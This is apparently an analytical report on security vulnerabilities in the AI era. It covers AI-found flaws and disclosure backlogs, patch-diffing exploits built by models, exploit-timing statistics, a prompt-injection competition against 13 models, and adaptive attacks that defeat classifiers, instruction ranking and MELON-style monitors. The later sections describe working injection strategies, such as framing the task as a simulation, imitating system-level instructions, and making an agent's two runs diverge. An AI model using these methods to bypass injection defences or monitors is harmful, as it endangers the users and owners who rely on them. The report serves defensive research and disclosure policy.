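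In the depletion model, AI could raise $\lambda$, so that searchers get through the same stock faster and the counts soon drop, or it could effectively increase $N$ by finding flaws that earlier methods would almost never have found. Evidence from Firefox so far suggests the second. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing a later model, Mythos Preview. If both models had been drawing on the same stock, the first search should have left slightly fewer flaws for the second. The two efforts weren't matched, so some of the increase may come from a bigger search. Still, the second search found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, in a browser that Shi and colleagues had found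 to be improving with age.

The Linux kernel is a similar case. Google's automated testing tool has been fuzzing it (feeding it random inputs to provoke crashes) since 2016. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) still found around 200 distinct crashes with the help of language models, and more than 20 of the bugs now have CVE numbers. One bug had gone unnoticed through over four years of fuzzing and several rounds of code review. It appeared only when two distant pieces of code ran at almost the same moment, and fuzzers spend little time on code that has stopped producing new results. The AI agent identified the related functions and directed the fuzzer to them.

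A decline in discoveries may therefore show only that one search method has found all the flaws it can. The searchers in Ozment and Schechter's study had no such tools, so the study's 67.6% figure is best understood as a share of the flaws that people could find at the time.

Finding a flaw doesn't remove it, though, and Glasswing's counts of flaws disclosed and patched are less encouraging for defenders. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's May figures for these, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The CVE counts come from Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also gives the November total of findings.

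| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 629 |
| Published CVEs, by VulnCheck's count | 126 (mid-year) | 442 |

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of disclosed flaws not known to be patched therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

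False alarms explain only part of the gap between 23,019 findings and 126 CVEs. Outside firms and Anthropic had reviewed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were in fact high or critical. People had not yet reviewed most of the findings. Anthropic also normally withholds details for up to 90 days, and some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory.

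The larger totals, however, may overstate the number of real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidates" as everything the model proposed before any human check. Maintainers can also be stricter than reviewers. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

Other counts differ widely. In November, VulnCheck found only 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. The two had also disagreed in September. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the project's verified flaws at 129,000 or more in October. That total probably includes partners' own software, which would explain most of the difference. Partners can fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer, so the open-source backlog may overstate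 the problem for software as a whole.

Some of the waiting flaws disappear because others fix them first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November the ledger marked about 1,654 findings, or 4.4%, as duplicates. That is close to RAND's one-year figure, but probably by coincidence. A duplicate may be a flaw that Anthropic's own model found twice. The September ledger had also marked only two duplicates, so much of the increase could come from recording them late.

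### A competition to attack 13 models

These counts cover flaws in code. The best large-scale evidence on whether attackers run out of model weaknesses comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that produced the email scenario described earlier. Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

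The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 8.5%, and at least one attack succeeded against it in each of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least vulnerable at 0.5%, but attacks still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37. Attacks succeeded more often against tool-using agents (4.8%) than against screen-operating agents (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%).

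For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to work as any of the first thousand. At first sight, this resembles Rescorla's constant rate of discovery, with no sign that the supply of flaws was running out.

But the software studies count each flaw only once, while the Arena competition removed an attack only if it was identical to an earlier one against the same model in the same scenario. Changing a single character was enough to make a new entry. Nobody repaired the models between attempts, either. If a model had exactly one weakness, which worked 3% of the time, attackers who kept using it would score about three successes per hundred attempts indefinitely, and the graph would be a straight line. The Arena's straight lines could therefore come from thousands of separate weaknesses or from very few.

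Participants seem to have reused attacks heavily. For several models the line became steeper somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were repeating something that worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all presenting the task to the model as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort all the attempts by approach and, after checking the results by hand, identified 27 strategies. The participants therefore found 8,648 flaws if each successful attack counts as one, or 27 if each strategy does. To measure depletion, someone would have to count new strategies per thousand attempts, or block each weakness as it appeared and see whether attackers slowed down.

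The researchers also ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, often beat other weak models but succeeded against Opus 0% of the time. An attack that beats the strongest model therefore usually works on the others.

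Ordinary code flaws seldom carry over like this unless two programs share code. If attackers working on different models keep finding the same few tricks, the equivalent of $p$ in Rescorla's inequality is much higher for model weaknesses than RAND's 5.7%. Defenders would then have more reason to look for these weaknesses, provided somebody can remove the ones they find. Far fewer of the 2,679 attacks succeeded against a newer Gemini model than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The transfer rates aren't a direct estimate of $p$, because they come from attacks that had already succeeded once, and an attack didn't always work again even on its original model.

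The success rates probably overstate what a stranger could achieve against a working product. Participants knew more than real attackers usually would and got immediate feedback, and the organisers had asked for the usual protective filters to be off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might do better. Less information and working filters would make the lines on the graph less steep, but wouldn't necessarily make them bend, because an unfixed weakness can keep producing successes at the lower rate.

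## Disclosure and the time attackers take to act

A discovered flaw stays dangerous until someone who can fix it learns about it, and the fix helps only owners who know they need it. Owners learn from advisories which versions are affected and what to switch off until they install the fix, but attackers read the same advisories and learn where to look.

Security researchers have long disagreed about how to disclose vulnerabilities. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the two positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish vulnerabilities openly to force defenders to act. Developers and national response teams prefer responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer privately, agree on time for a patch and publish later.

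A fixed deadline combines the two. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now publishes details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. It will cut the period to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. A deadline is a threat to publish, so it depends on the finder following through. By mid-2026, more than 150 of Anthropic's Glasswing findings had passed their deadlines without any new disclosures from the company, as Garrity complained. Volunteers were already behind on their fixes, though, so publishing on time might not have made anyone safer.

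In the exposure formula, $W = F + L - T$, disclosure can shorten the wait for a fix ($F$) by putting pressure on the developer, and the delay in installing it ($L$) by alerting owners. It can also bring the first attack ($T$) forward. Disclosure reduces exposure if it shortens $F + L$ by more than it shortens $T$.

### What a patch gives away

Releasing a fix can reveal the flaw even if the developer publishes no details. An attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work out what the change prevents, which is called patch diffing. If the new version checks the length of a file name, for example, the old one probably mishandled long file names. A flaw that attackers exploit after the patch is out is called an n-day.

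Patch diffing is easiest with open-source software, where the attacker can read the changed lines. Commercial software usually arrives as a compiled program, without the names and comments that explain what each part does. The attacker has to reconstruct these first, which used to take an expert days or weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found in a 2020 analysis that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. Both figures appear in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how much its models shorten the work.

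Xiao and colleagues gave the models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model saw the changed source code, but not the advisory or the test Mozilla wrote for the fix. It first had to produce an input that crashed the old version but not the patched one, which shows that it had found the right flaw. Claude Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 were done within 40 minutes. It then turned eight of the crashes into working exploits in roughly 12 hours. The next-best model, Opus 4.8, produced two exploits.

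Mozilla's fixes become public in its source code before users receive them, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, and users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing that fix. So for open-source software, the time attackers have to develop an exploit can start well before the official patch date, as it did with Log4j.

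In the second test, Mythos Preview worked from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without source code. It triggered 18 of the flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14. This suggests that the ratings assume a level of difficulty that no longer holds, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about attackers' behaviour.

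These conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine alone, whereas an attack on a whole browser usually combines an engine flaw with others. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has an account on the machine. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. University researchers have run a similar test on several companies' models, which is useful because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models looking capable.

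*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 53 open-source projects. Agents received the old and new compiled programs with all names removed, but no source code or description of the flaw. An agent was credited with recovering the flaw if it submitted an input that triggered the expected memory error in only the old version, and with exploiting it if it broke into a running copy of the old program and read a secret file. The researchers then checked by hand how the agent had got the file, to rule out cheating.

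| Test | What the agent had | Flaw triggered | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | Changed source code | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | Compiled programs, function names, advisory | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| CyberBinGym, Codex with GPT-5.6 | Compiled programs only | 88 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| CyberBinGym, Claude Code with Opus 5 | Compiled programs only | 85 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
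| CyberBinGym, Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | Compiled programs only | 64 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In every row, finding the flaw was much easier than exploiting it. A crash shows that the program has mishandled its memory, but the attacker still has to control what goes into that memory and what the program does next. Codex, the best agent at exploiting flaws, took about two hours and cost about $28 per task on average.

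The researchers also ran Codex on 20 of the tasks without the patched program, to see how much the patch helps. Codex triggered the flaw in 18 tasks when it had both versions and in 11 when it had only the old one. Having the patched version also raised the number of exploits from two to five (10% to 25%). Three extra exploits could easily be luck, but the larger gain in triggering flaws is less likely to be, and the records of the agents' work are further evidence that the patch helps. In 17 of the 26 successful attacks by all the agents, differences between the versions led directly to the flaw that the agent exploited. In another seven, the patch influenced the search less directly. Codex sometimes rejected the patched flaw as too weak to be worth exploiting and looked for a better one in the same program.

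The 20% figure is probably too high for well-protected software. Codex had exploited 20 programs, but it succeeded on only two of them after Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt them with standard protections against memory attacks. The figure may be too low for a determined attacker, who can try again. On a 20-task subset, the exploit rate rose from 11.7% with one attempt to 25% with three. Any such rate also goes out of date quickly as models improve. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.5 could turn two patches into a crash, while Opus 4.8 could do so with 11.

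So models can now easily use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and sometimes to write an exploit. But these tests measured what models can do in a laboratory, not when attackers strike.

### Why published times to exploit disagree

Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, so attacks began on average a week before the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this as a sign that exploitation now routinely starts before a patch is out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

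VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from CVE publication to known exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its addition to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security firm Flashpoint put the average time to exploit in 2025 at 44 days. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) found that attacks on 36% of exploited flaws began within a day of publication.

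| Measure | Result | Flaws included | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Mean of −7 days | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks | Patch to first attack |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Median of 5 days | Flaws on CISA's list | Publication to CISA listing |
| CrowdSec, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 85% within 30 days | 332 flaws | Publication to first attack seen |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days | 495 flaws of any age | CVE publication to first evidence of attack |

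Most of the disagreement comes from which flaws each study includes. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered 138 vulnerabilities disclosed that year that it had tracked as exploited, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. None of these could have had a four-year delay by the time of the analysis. VulnCheck includes every flaw for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the half-year, however old the flaw, and about 11% of them were more than four years old.

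In an invented example, attackers start exploiting 11 flaws this year, and each flaw's CVE entry came out on the same day as its patch. Five of the flaws are new, and the first attacks on them came 40, 10 and 2 days before the patch and 5 and 12 days after it, a mean delay of −7 days. The other six date from earlier years, and attackers first exploited them 80, 200, 400, 700, 1,000 and 1,500 days after their patches. Across all 11, the median delay is 80 days and the mean is about 350 days, and attackers had exploited 27% of the flaws by the day their CVE entries came out. Mandiant's and VulnCheck's headline figures could therefore both be right about the same attackers.

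Measured times to exploitation also depend on the starting date. Mandiant counts from the patch, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes. VulnCheck counts from CVE publication, which Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, uses as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. That date can be late. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, Garrity said that attackers exploited some flaws after they appeared in public advisories but before they got a CVE entry. A flaw attacked on or before the day its CVE is published is therefore not always a zero-day.

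VulnCheck's own figures seem to point in opposite directions. The median fell by a third, which looks like faster attacks, yet the share of flaws exploited by publication day also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%. The counts by age explain how both can happen:

| From CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Publication day or earlier | 29.0% | 23.4% |
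| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year | 36.2% | 29.9% |

The first two rows add up to 38.0% for 2025 and 38.6% for 2026. The share attacked within a month of publication therefore hardly changed, although more of those attacks came after publication and fewer before it. The median fell because the share of old flaws shrank.

That needn't mean attackers got faster. The number of CVEs published rose 45% from the previous half-year, so attackers had many more new flaws to choose from, which alone would lower the typical age of the ones they used. A fairer test is to count how many of the flaws published in each period were attacked within 31 days. VulnCheck found roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

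The fall in Mandiant's mean from five days in 2023 to −7 in 2025 is also hard to interpret. A zero-day always adds a negative number to the mean, and 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 analysis were zero-days. But there is no sign of a surge since then. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The mean could have fallen because attackers exploited n-days sooner, because they used zero-days for longer before anyone noticed, or because the mix of cases changed.

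The dates are also rough. First attacks often go unreported, or victims give only the month or quarter, as CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes. The change from −1 to −7 days is small compared with that imprecision. The long decline from 63 days is more convincing, although the Zero Day Clock project, which Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) cites, starts much higher, with a median of 771 days for 2018.

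Some of the most alarming figures apply only to flaws that are already easy to attack. CrowdStrike found that, among the exploited flaws it observed that had public exploit code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest took 35 minutes, according to *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026). Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). All these studies leave out the large majority of flaws, which attackers never exploit.

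Patching can still help when the average time to exploit is negative, because time to exploit is measured to the first known attack on anybody, and most owners are not the first victim. For example, at least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more started afterwards. An owner who patched on the first day would have avoided those three, unless an earlier group had already got in.

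AI may still be speeding up attacks in ways that these half-yearly figures were too early to show. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Earlier in the year, VulnCheck had called the effect "real but modest". The laboratory tests make faster attacks on patched flaws very plausible, and I'd expect them to show up first in the number of attacks in the month after a flaw is published.

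### Langflow: attacks within a day of the advisory

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026 its developers published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017, an ordinary code flaw. Langflow lets strangers run workflows that an owner has made public, but it also ran program code they sent along on the owner's server.

The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC, and within hours Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. The first attack on a decoy came at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable part and explained how the code got in. Less than five hours after the first attempt, one attacker was copying the server's stored settings, which in a typical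 Langflow installation include database passwords and keys for paid AI services.

The first attack took at most 20 hours and may have come sooner, because Sysdig was not watching for attacks before it set up its decoys. Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours, but four of them sent identical requests and were probably used by one operator.

Owners who wanted to patch had no reliable release to install. The release notes for Langflow 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in its code, so they ran the exploit, by then public, against that version, and it worked. The developers confirmed that the fix would come in version 1.9.0, which was still unreleased on 26 March. In the meantime, the researchers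 recommended a development build that blocked the attack. Version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, according to the security vendor Penligent.

As with Log4Shell, the time to exploit depends on the clock:

| Clock | Result |
|---|---|
| Advisory to first attack seen | 20 hours |
| Advisory to VulnCheck listing (19 March) | 2 days |
| Advisory to CISA listing (25 March) | 8 days |
| Release of version 1.9.0 to first attack seen | −27 days |

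With Log4Shell, nearly all of a slow company's exposure came from its own delay. With Langflow, $F$ was 28 days and $T$ about one, so even an owner who installed version 1.9.0 on the day it came out had been exposed for 27 days. Faster patching could not have prevented this. Until the release, owners could only take Langflow off the public internet, block the vulnerable function or rely on a development build.

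Langflow's case also shows a drawback of disclosing a flaw before a fix is ready. The advisory gave owners an early warning they could act on, but it also gave attackers nearly everything they needed to exploit the flaw. Some attackers might have found it without the advisory, since the code was public, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

Langflow may not be typical of agent software. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers acted fastest against security tools, developer tools, device-management systems and desktop applications. AI products were a separate category in that comparison and were not among the fastest four. Delays also vary widely among Langflow's own flaws. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists 11 that joined VulnCheck's list between January and August 2026, compared with only one before that year. One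 of the 11 has a CVE number from 2024 but did not reach the list until August 2026.

It is also uncertain when attackers first exploited these flaws. CISA had listed only six of the 12 Langflow flaws by the time Reiter and colleagues wrote, and it listed those six between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did. Some of the listing dates may also reflect when somebody began watching for attacks. VulnCheck put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys after noticing attackers' interest, and decoys detect attacks that would otherwise go unrecorded.

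### Reporting a weakness in a model

Langflow's developers could describe the flaw, give it a number and eventually name a version that fixed it. Developers of agents can do the same for model-mediated flaws, such as the one in OpenClaw's guard on its settings. A weakness in the model itself fits this process badly, first because it may be impossible to confirm.

Engelberg and Ouzan needed one successful run of the exploit to show that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. A model may obey a hostile email on one run and ignore the identical email on the next. If an attack succeeds with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance that $n$ attempts in a row all fail is

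$$(1-q)^n$$

If a reported attack works 5% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and could easily close the report by mistake. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 59 attempts at that rate, and 598 if the attack works 0.5% of the time. The same calculation applies when testing a repair. A user's statement that an attack worked is useful evidence about Langflow but much weaker evidence about a model, so a report about a model needs to include the success rate, the number of attempts, the exact model version and the surrounding set-up, including the tools and any filters.

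A reported weakness may also affect several companies' models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had succeeded against the strongest model often worked on the others too. Log4Shell affected thousands of products, but one project could write the fix for all of them. When several AI models share a weakness, each developer has to change its own model, and publishing the weakness once the first developer has finished exposes the other developers' customers. Telling every developer privately avoids this, but more people then know about the weakness before it is fixed, and publication has to wait for the slowest developer.

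*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and other specialists in software security, machine learning and law, addresses this problem. It proposes standard report forms for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. It also calls for shared infrastructure to send a report to every developer the flaw may affect, partly because jailbreaks often transfer between companies' models. Standard forms would make attacks easier to reproduce, and shared infrastructure would make it easier to tell several developers at once, but neither would give the developers a fix.

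Without a fix, it is unclear what the end of a disclosure deadline should mean. Project Zero's 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that a developer can do something decisive in that time, and that the finder can check whether it has. An advisory for Langflow can instruct owners to install version 1.9.0. An advisory for a model might instead report that an attack succeeds 1% of the time against a newer version, down from 8%. That is useful to know, but owners can't treat the problem as fixed, and a slightly reworded attack may have a different success rate.

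Publishing a prompt injection also gives attackers more than publishing a software vulnerability does. Attackers had to turn Langflow's advisory into an exploit, and each Windows exploit in Anthropic's test cost about $2,000 to build from a patch. A prompt injection is ordinary text, so anyone who publishes a working example has published the attack itself. A researcher can withhold the wording and describe only the general approach, such as presenting the task to the model as a simulation. This makes the attack harder to copy, but writing a new version takes far less skill than exploiting a memory error, and other researchers can't check the result without the original wording.

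Public exploit code for ordinary software has the same drawback, as CrowdStrike's 35 minutes shows. But a software researcher can usually wait until a fix is out, and the code is then harmless to everyone who has installed the fix. When developers can only reduce a weakness, a complete fix may never come.

Models that run on their developer's own servers have one advantage over ordinary software, because the developer can change them without sending customers a new copy that attackers could compare with the old one. Attackers can test the new model's behaviour, but that doesn't point them to a changed line as a patch does. The developer therefore has a good reason to make changes quietly, but people who run agents on the model may never learn that it was weak, or that a change has altered how their agent behaves. If anyone can download a model's weights, attackers can compare versions, though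 the differences are spread over billions of numbers and are much harder to interpret than a few changed lines of code.

When a model has a weakness, I think the most useful people to tell are often the owners and developers of agents, not only the company that trained the model. They can remove a permission, or make the agent ask before it sends anything out, on the day they hear about the attack. At present the report may not reach them. OpenClaw's maintainers, for instance, usually close reports that show only a prompt injection, because they can't fix it in code, so no advisory goes out to the owners who could have limited the damage.

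## Whether a trained model can be patched

OpenClaw's developers stopped strangers from gaining access by using someone else's display name. They deleted one comparison from the code, so that only an approved permanent ID passes the check. Anyone can read the changed lines, confirm that display names no longer affect the result, and write a test that fails if the comparison comes back. Code patches can fail too, as the first one for Log4j did, but a reviewer can then identify the case the patch missed.

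When a model obeys a hostile email, the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer set by training, rather than from a line of code. The rule the model should follow is also hard to state. "Ignore instructions in emails" would be wrong whenever a user asks the agent to do what a colleague's email requests. The developer wants the model to follow only the instructions that the user would want it to follow, which takes judgement in each case. Developers have four main ways to improve that judgement or catch its mistakes.

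### Four ways to change a model's behaviour

One way to patch a model is to train it further on attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write indirect injections targeting sensitive information in realistic scenarios. It then trained Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the hidden instructions and answer the user's original request. The company reports that this training made attacks succeed less often without significantly hurting performance on normal tasks.

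Such training protects every product that uses the model, at least against attacks like those in the examples. But it changes the same numbers the model uses for everything else, so the developer has to retest abilities that have nothing to do with security. New versions sometimes get worse. VentureBeat notes that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tests of prompt injection. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The cause could be anything that changed between versions, and there is no list of changed lines to help narrow it down. Because training and retesting take time, developers usually release this kind of repair with a new model.

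Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, for example the system's own rules first, then the user's requests, then whatever the tools bring in. They label each piece of text with its source and train the model on examples where the sources conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. This directly addresses the problem that a user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text. However, the model can still fail to follow the ranking, and an attacker can write an email that imitates a message from a higher-ranked source. A ranking that is too strict also breaks useful requests, such as asking an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared document. Since the model has to learn the ranking, this repair is about as slow as the first.

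A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that labels the main model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. The developer trains it on examples of attacks and harmless text, then chooses how suspicious a text must be before the software blocks it. The main model doesn't change, so it keeps its abilities, and the developer can update the classifier without waiting for a new version of the main model. The drawback is false alarms. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work, and the two can be hard to tell apart when an attack looks like a routine note about company procedure.

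The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the instructions that a product places before every conversation. The developer rewrites some text, tests it and puts it on its servers, possibly within a day. Anthropic says it used this as a stopgap for Mythos 5. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely dealt with problems in some areas of child safety, and the company left the training fix to future releases. But a system prompt protects only the product that contains it, so a customer who builds an agent directly on the model starts without it. New wording can also interfere with other instructions in the prompt.

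Companies use several of these together and repeat the process. In the cycle Google describes for its Workspace products, its own testers and outside programmes look for new injection attacks, and its developers then update the defences. Companies have to test whether an update worked, and the result depends on which attacks they include.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers who propose a defence commonly test it against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, or against a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither test is good evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence first. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to beat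 each specific defence. Most of the 12 had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

All the attacks used the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. The team ran this loop in four ways.

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording should help. The researchers consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
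- In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacking model had five tries per session, seeing the response and a score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and trained the attacker on what scored well.
- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scored them from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people attacked by hand in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

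The table gives the results of the automated attacks. A range means the researchers tried the defence on four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against injection. The fixed attack in those rows is a standard template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for testing agents.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
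|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers set trusted text apart | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 5% | 96% |
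| Protect AI | Classifier | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 0–23% | 71–95% |

The paper's text reports that attacks on two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, went from succeeding as little as 1% of the time with fixed attacks to more than 95% with the search attack, but this is true of only some models. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the search attack succeeded 99% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack already succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded only 47% of the time against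 Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

GPT-5 Mini without a defence is arguably the clearest case for the paper's argument. The fixed attack never worked on it, but the search attack succeeded 75% of the time, so anyone relying on the fixed test would have thought the model immune. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add nothing, but Spotlighting seems to have helped this model, since the search attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger budget would also bring high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

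The defences based on training failed mainly because the attacking model learned to imitate system-level instructions, which is a weakness of any defence that ranks instructions by source. Similarly, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect models against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model during training did make it meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of attack used in training. Google DeepMind's automated attacker is at least closer to this method than a fixed list of attacks would be.

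Three of the four classifiers made the agent noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 59% with Model Armor and only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard was the hardest classifier to beat, but it nearly halved the number of tasks completed. With PromptGuard the agent completed 72%, but search attacks still succeeded 94% of the time instead of 100%. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

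Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but wasn't necessary. On Llama, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had full details. With those details, the model wrote texts that told the agent to behave differently in the second run, so that the two runs MELON compares would not match.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search.

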